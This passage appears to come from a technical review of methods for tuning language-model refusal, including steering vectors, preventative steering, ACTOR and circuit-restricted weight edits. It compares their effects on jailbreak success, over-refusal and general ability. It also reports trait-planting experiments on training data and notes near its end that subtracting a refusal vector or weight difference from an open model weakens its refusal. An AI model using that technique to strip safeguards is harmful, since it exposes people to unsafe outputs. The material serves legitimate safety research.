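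To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They changed 5% of the examples in each of two training stages. After training on the goblin data, the model discussed goblins in about half its responses to one set of test prompts. Adding a trait's vector during training substantially reduced that trait, as did using a training prompt that asked for it and lowering the reward for showing it. Deleting the tokens that carried the trait was less reliable for broad traits such as formality.

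These experiments support the mechanism under favourable conditions, because the researchers knew exactly which trait to look for. In real data, a developer first has to find the trait. Bhalla and colleagues did this for Dolci, a public set of preferred and rejected responses, by comparing which sparse autoencoder features were active in the two kinds of response. Predictions based on this comparison accounted for about 90% of the variation in how groups of features changed after training.

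The search also found that some of the preferred responses in Dolci complied with unsafe requests. The model's overall safety score fell after preference training. In one published example, the model refused and redirected the user before this training, but afterward it largely followed the request and added disclaimers. Refusal can therefore weaken during ordinary training without steering, which makes the effect of steering harder to measure.

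### An audit of refusal after preventative steering

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how preventative steering changes refusal. They used persona vectors, an existing method for extracting personality traits, to compute vectors for sycophancy and hallucination. They fine-tuned three models on data showing one of the traits while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3.

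The table gives the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded at strengths 0 and 3. The trait columns show how strongly the model still expressed the trait at strength 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, trait expression was 89% to 100%.

| Model | Attacks, hallucination vector | Hallucination left | Attacks, sycophancy vector | Sycophancy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
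| Qwen-2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96% on hallucination. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points within any series of strengths, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change in refusal.

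The fine-tuning data probably explains much of this. With no steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data and 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The other two models showed the same gap. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data itself weakened refusal and that steering mostly counteracted this.

They don't say why a hallucination vector would do that, but it may be because different kinds of refusal overlap. A model that invents an answer has failed to admit that it doesn't know, and Son and colleagues found that refusals for lack of knowledge point in largely the same direction as safety refusals. A hallucination vector may therefore suppress both. If adding the vector during training already suppresses refusal, the weights don't have to learn to do so. Measuring the vector's similarity to each model's refusal direction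 could test this.

If this explanation is right, a vector that is too strong could leave a model refusing more than it did before fine-tuning, as in the fourth row of the invented example. The audit couldn't have shown this, because it used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest and didn't measure over-refusal. It also doesn't report attack success for the original models, so we can't tell whether steering returned refusal to its original level or raised it further.

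The safety tests also gave conflicting results. When the hallucination vector brought the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the two Qwen models close to zero, the smaller model still complied with roughly 25% to 30% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and the larger one with 37% to 43%. With the sycophancy vector, HarmBench attacks on Llama succeeded more often, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%, but the StrongREJECT score, where lower is safer, fell from 67% to 61%.

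Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes with the sycophancy vector may be due to chance. The drops of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. On Llama, though, attack success reached its lowest value, 14.5%, at strength 2.25 and rose at higher strengths.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors at inference time in the original models, which had not been trained on the trait data. They measured only the traits and the coherence of the text, not refusal. Subtraction brought both traits below 6%, though on Llama the hallucination vector also cut coherence to 40%. Because the models started from such different levels of the trait, these results don't show which method works better, nor do they show which is safer.

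### ACTOR: training one layer towards shifted activations

In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a refusal vector to set a training target. Their method, ACTOR, trains a single layer so that its activations move away from refusal on harmless prompts and towards it on harmful ones. ACTOR needs labelled prompts but no example responses.

They first compute a difference-in-means vector $R$ from 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts, at the layer where the two groups separate best. The target for a prompt's activation $a$ is then

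$$a^{\text{target}} = a \mp \alpha\,\operatorname{Proj}_R(a), \qquad \operatorname{Proj}_R(a) = \frac{R \cdot a}{\lVert R \rVert^2}\,R$$

The sign is negative for ordinary and pseudo-harmful prompts and positive for harmful ones. Training increases the cosine similarity between the layer's activation and this target. The software regularly recalculates $R$ as the model changes.

The shift is proportional to the activation's projection onto $R$. Dabas and colleagues chose this rule after measuring how much of the refusal vector they had to subtract before Llama-2-7B would answer each over-refused prompt. That amount had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the projection, which therefore accounted for about 40% of the variation.

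In a simple threshold example, the proportional rule improves only modestly on a uniform shift. If a model refuses whenever the score along $R$ is above 6, two harmless prompts that score 7 and 9 need to move by 1 and 3. Subtracting 3 from both gives 4 and 6, while subtracting a third of each score gives about 4.7 and 6. The proportional rule still moves the first prompt too far, but by less. In practice the difference was much larger, because training with uniform shifts made the model produce nonsense.

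The values of α are tiny (0.0015 for Llama-2-7B, for example). ACTOR recalculates each target from the model's current activations before every update, so small shifts can accumulate. The total shift therefore depends on the learning rate and length of training as well as α. Larger values of α quickly made the model less safe, so this method also needs careful tuning.

The next table compares ACTOR with three inference-time methods and with ordinary fine-tuning on example responses. The first number is the share of pseudo-harmful prompts answered, averaged over five test sets, and the second is the share of plain harmful AdvBench requests refused.

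| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.5% / 99.6% | 71.8% / 94.0% |
| SelfCD | 82.6% / 95.8% | 75.6% / 87.1% |
| SCANS | 80.4% / 99.2% | 63.5% / 93.7% |
| Surgical | 86.4% / 99.4% | 75.6% / 91.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.3% / 99.0% | 72.5% / 94.2% |
| ACTOR | 90.7% / 99.0% | 77.0% / 92.5% |

ACTOR answered more pseudo-harmful prompts than any other method tested on both models. The gain was large on Llama but only about 5 points on Gemma, where refusal of harmful requests also fell by 1.5 points. General ability hardly changed on either model. Training took 4 minutes on one H100 processor, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning baseline may have been weaker than necessary, because its learning rate was 100 times higher than ACTOR's.

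Changing the examples used to compute the vector affected the inference-time methods much more than it affected ACTOR. When Dabas and colleagues computed Surgical's vector from OKTest instead of OR-Bench, Llama's average compliance fell from 86.4% to 63.9%. SCANS's results also varied widely across three sources of harmful prompts, while ACTOR's stayed fairly stable.

ACTOR also generalized to new kinds of pseudo-harmful prompt. When its only pseudo-harmful training examples were 25 XSTest questions, Llama answered 73.1% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 29.5% before training. When they were 25 OR-Bench prompts instead, it answered 94.7% of the XSTest questions, up from 80%. This is good evidence that the trained layer learned more than the style of one dataset.

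Dabas and colleagues describe ACTOR as robust to distribution shift without testing it on jailbreak prompts. They measured safety only on AdvBench's plain requests, and Goyal and Daumé's results show that a model can handle those well and still fail on disguised ones.

### Adding a difference between fine-tuned weights

Weight steering applies the logic of a contrastive vector to the weights themselves. Fierro and Roger proposed the version discussed here in 2025. It fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then adds the difference to the original model:

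$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

Suppose two of the original weights are (2.0, 1.0). They become (2.5, 1.4) in a copy trained on refusals and (1.7, 1.4) in a copy trained on compliant answers. The difference between the copies is (0.8, 0), so adding it to the original weights at α = 1 gives (2.8, 1.0). Training changed the second weight by the same amount in both copies, perhaps because both learned to write short stock phrases, so that change cancels out.

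Putting the steering effect into the weights lets the developer adjust its strength without training again, unlike ordinary fine-tuning. The effect can also vary with the prompt, rather than being a constant shift, because the changed weights act on activations that differ between prompts.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, restrict the change to a small part of the network. Their method works as follows:

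1. Run the model on harmful prompts followed by the start of a refusal, and again on the same prompts followed by the start of a compliant answer.
2. For each output channel of the feed-forward blocks, estimate how much replacing its activation from the first run with that from the second would change the next-token probabilities.
3. Select the 15% or 20% of channels with the largest effects. These make up the circuit, which contains less than 5% of the model's weights.
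4. Fine-tune the two copies on refusals and compliant answers, allowing only the circuit's weights to change.
5. Add the difference to the original model at a chosen strength.

They made separate edits for five categories of request: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. Some health and legal prompts would be acceptable in many products, so "harmful" here means anything the operator wants refused.

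In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected channels were concentrated in the early layers and the last layer. The sets for any two categories had an average overlap of 0.57 (channels in both sets divided by channels in either), compared with about 0.11 expected for random sets of the same size. This overlap fits the earlier evidence that different refusal vectors act through much the same mechanism. However, the two runs contain different words, so some of the early channels may simply process those words instead of contributing to the decision to refuse.

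### Weight changes against activation steering

Kasliwal and colleagues compared these edits with inference-time steering on 500 harmful prompts per category and 500 ordinary harmless prompts. They tuned the methods to refuse similar shares of harmful prompts, which makes over-refusal easier to compare. The table gives averages over the five categories, calculated from their published results. It lists the share of harmless prompts refused first, then the share of harmful prompts refused. Weight steering here changes the same type of weights as C-Δθ but doesn't select a circuit.

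| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 2.2% / 58.7% | 22.6% / 78.9% | 14.4% / 62.8% |
| Weight steering | 8.3% / 65.0% | 10.3% / 73.6% | 5.2% / 65.9% |
| C-Δθ | 5.6% / 65.0% | 7.5% / 74.0% | 5.6% / 69.0% |

Unconditional steering with a fixed vector made the three models refuse 25.0%, 49.6% and 68.0% of the harmless prompts, while the unmodified models refused about 1% or less. Both weight-based methods caused far fewer of these unwanted refusals than the fixed vector at similar levels of wanted refusal.

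How C-Δθ compares with CAST, a conditional steering method, depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST refused fewer harmless prompts than C-Δθ, but also fewer harmful ones. On the two Gemma models, it refused many more harmless prompts than C-Δθ. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that C-Δθ is better overall, but Llama is an exception.

The circuit's benefit is smaller than it appears from the summary figures. On Llama, nearly all of C-Δθ's advantage over weight steering comes from the crime category, where over-refusal was 2.6% with C-Δθ and 15.4% with weight steering. In the other four categories, over-refusal averaged 6.3% and 6.5%, respectively. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the advantage to selecting the circuit, but the training also differed. They trained the unrestricted version on about 4,000 examples for 25 passes, and C-Δθ on 700 harmful prompts for 8 passes.

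A better-controlled test used the same training but selected the channels with the smallest estimated effects. Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts was about 20 points higher with the real circuit than with this reversed selection. On Gemma-3-4B, the average difference was less than 4 points, and the reversed selection produced more refusals in the health category. The choice of channels therefore seems to have mattered much more for Llama than for Gemma-3-4B.

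Kasliwal and colleagues also tested weight steering on all the linear layers of Gemma-3-4B, and report that it was consistently worse at matched refusal of harmful prompts. Their own results don't support this:

| Method | Strength | Harmless refused | Harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight steering | 1.0 | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| Full weight steering | 1.5 | 23.2% | 91.6% |
| C-Δθ | As chosen | 5.6% | 69.0% |

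The main comparison uses strength 1.5, where the full version refuses far more prompts than C-Δθ, both harmful and harmless. At 1.0, it comes close to C-Δθ's refusal rate on harmful prompts and refuses fewer harmless ones. The full version is harder to tune, because a small increase in strength sharply raised over-refusal in three of the five categories.

Fine-tuning only on refusals made models refuse many harmless prompts. On Gemma-3-4B, over-refusal ranged from 18.6% to 90.8%, depending on the category. Refusal-only fine-tuning is a poor proxy for ordinary refusal training, which also includes harmless prompts with helpful answers. The resulting weight change was also tested only at full strength, although it could have been scaled down like the others.

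The results come from a single training run per model and category, and some differ between tables. In the crime category, Llama-3.2-3B edited with C-Δθ refused 67.0% of harmful and 10.8% of harmless prompts in the main results, but 81.2% and 1.4% in the test of combined edits. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The harmless prompts were also easy to recognize as harmless. A typical one asks for three adjectives to describe a day, so the low over-refusal rates don't show how the edited models respond to harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process.

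### Behaviour on unfamiliar requests

C-Δθ made models refuse more disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%, depending on which category the edit targeted. This is encouraging because none of the training prompts contained jailbreak text. However, Kasliwal and colleagues ran this test only on the unmodified and C-Δθ models, so it doesn't show whether a weight change works better on disguised requests than a steering vector of the same strength.

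They also didn't test harmless requests disguised in similar ways. The edits raised refusal well outside their target categories, so some of the improvement may come from a general increase in refusal. After the edit for legal opinions, for example, Llama refused 98.9% of the crime requests in another benchmark, up from 88.3%.

This spread could help an operator who wants a broadly cautious model, but it limits how selective the method can be. An edit meant only to stop a chatbot from giving legal opinions may also change how it handles everything else. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, but scores for following detailed instructions fell by up to 8.5 points on Llama.

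### Costs, side effects and missing tests

The table compares the approaches. "Not tested" means not tested in the refusal studies described in this section, and the row for weight steering covers only the tests by Kasliwal and colleagues.

| Approach | Examples needed | Work per response | How to undo it | Side effects | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Often 64 to 256 | One addition per steered layer and token | Stop adding it | Over-refusal or unsafe answers; lower accuracy at high strength | Weaker against jailbreaks when used to reduce refusal |
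| Preventative steering | The fine-tuning data, plus examples for the vector | None | Restore the earlier weights | MMLU steady; over-refusal **not tested** | Adaptive attacks **not tested** |
| ACTOR | 128 for the vector, plus a few hundred training prompts | None | Restore one layer | MMLU steady | Works on new pseudo-harmful prompts; jailbreaks **not tested** |
| Weight steering | About 4,000 per category | None | Subtract the change | Some over-refusal; general ability **not tested** | **Not tested** |
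| C-Δθ | 700 harmful prompts per category, plus matched harmless ones | None | Subtract the change | Some over-refusal; worse instruction-following on Llama | More jailbreaks refused; disguised harmless requests **not tested** |

Putting the steering effect into the weights mainly simplifies engineering, because an edited model runs on any standard serving system, while steering needs software that supports the intervention. It usually saves little computation per response. Adding a vector to Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 additions per token at each steered layer, which is negligible for a layer with roughly 200 million weights. The saving is larger for methods that run the model twice, such as SelfCD.

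Changing the weights gives the operator less flexibility than using a steering vector. Weight steering still has an adjustable strength, but each setting needs either its own copy of the changed weights or software that applies the weight difference when needed. A developer who has used preventative steering or ACTOR generally has to train the model again to change its refusal threshold.

Combining several weight edits weakens them. Kasliwal and colleagues merged the edits for sexual content and health advice on Gemma-3-4B by averaging the changes where the circuits overlapped and halving them elsewhere. The merged model refused 82.2% of the sexual requests and 39.6% of the health requests, compared with 88.2% and 53.0% for the separate edits. Over-refusal fell from about 6% to 1.6%. Halving a change weakens it, which would reduce both wanted and unwanted refusals, so the lower over-refusal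 doesn't necessarily mean the merged model is more selective.

Weight differences carry the same risk as refusal vectors, since anyone with an open model can subtract one to weaken refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues therefore plan to publish the strengthened models but vet requests for the weight differences and the circuit locations. This may slow an attacker, but if the original model is public, anyone can compute the difference by subtracting its weights from those of the strengthened model.
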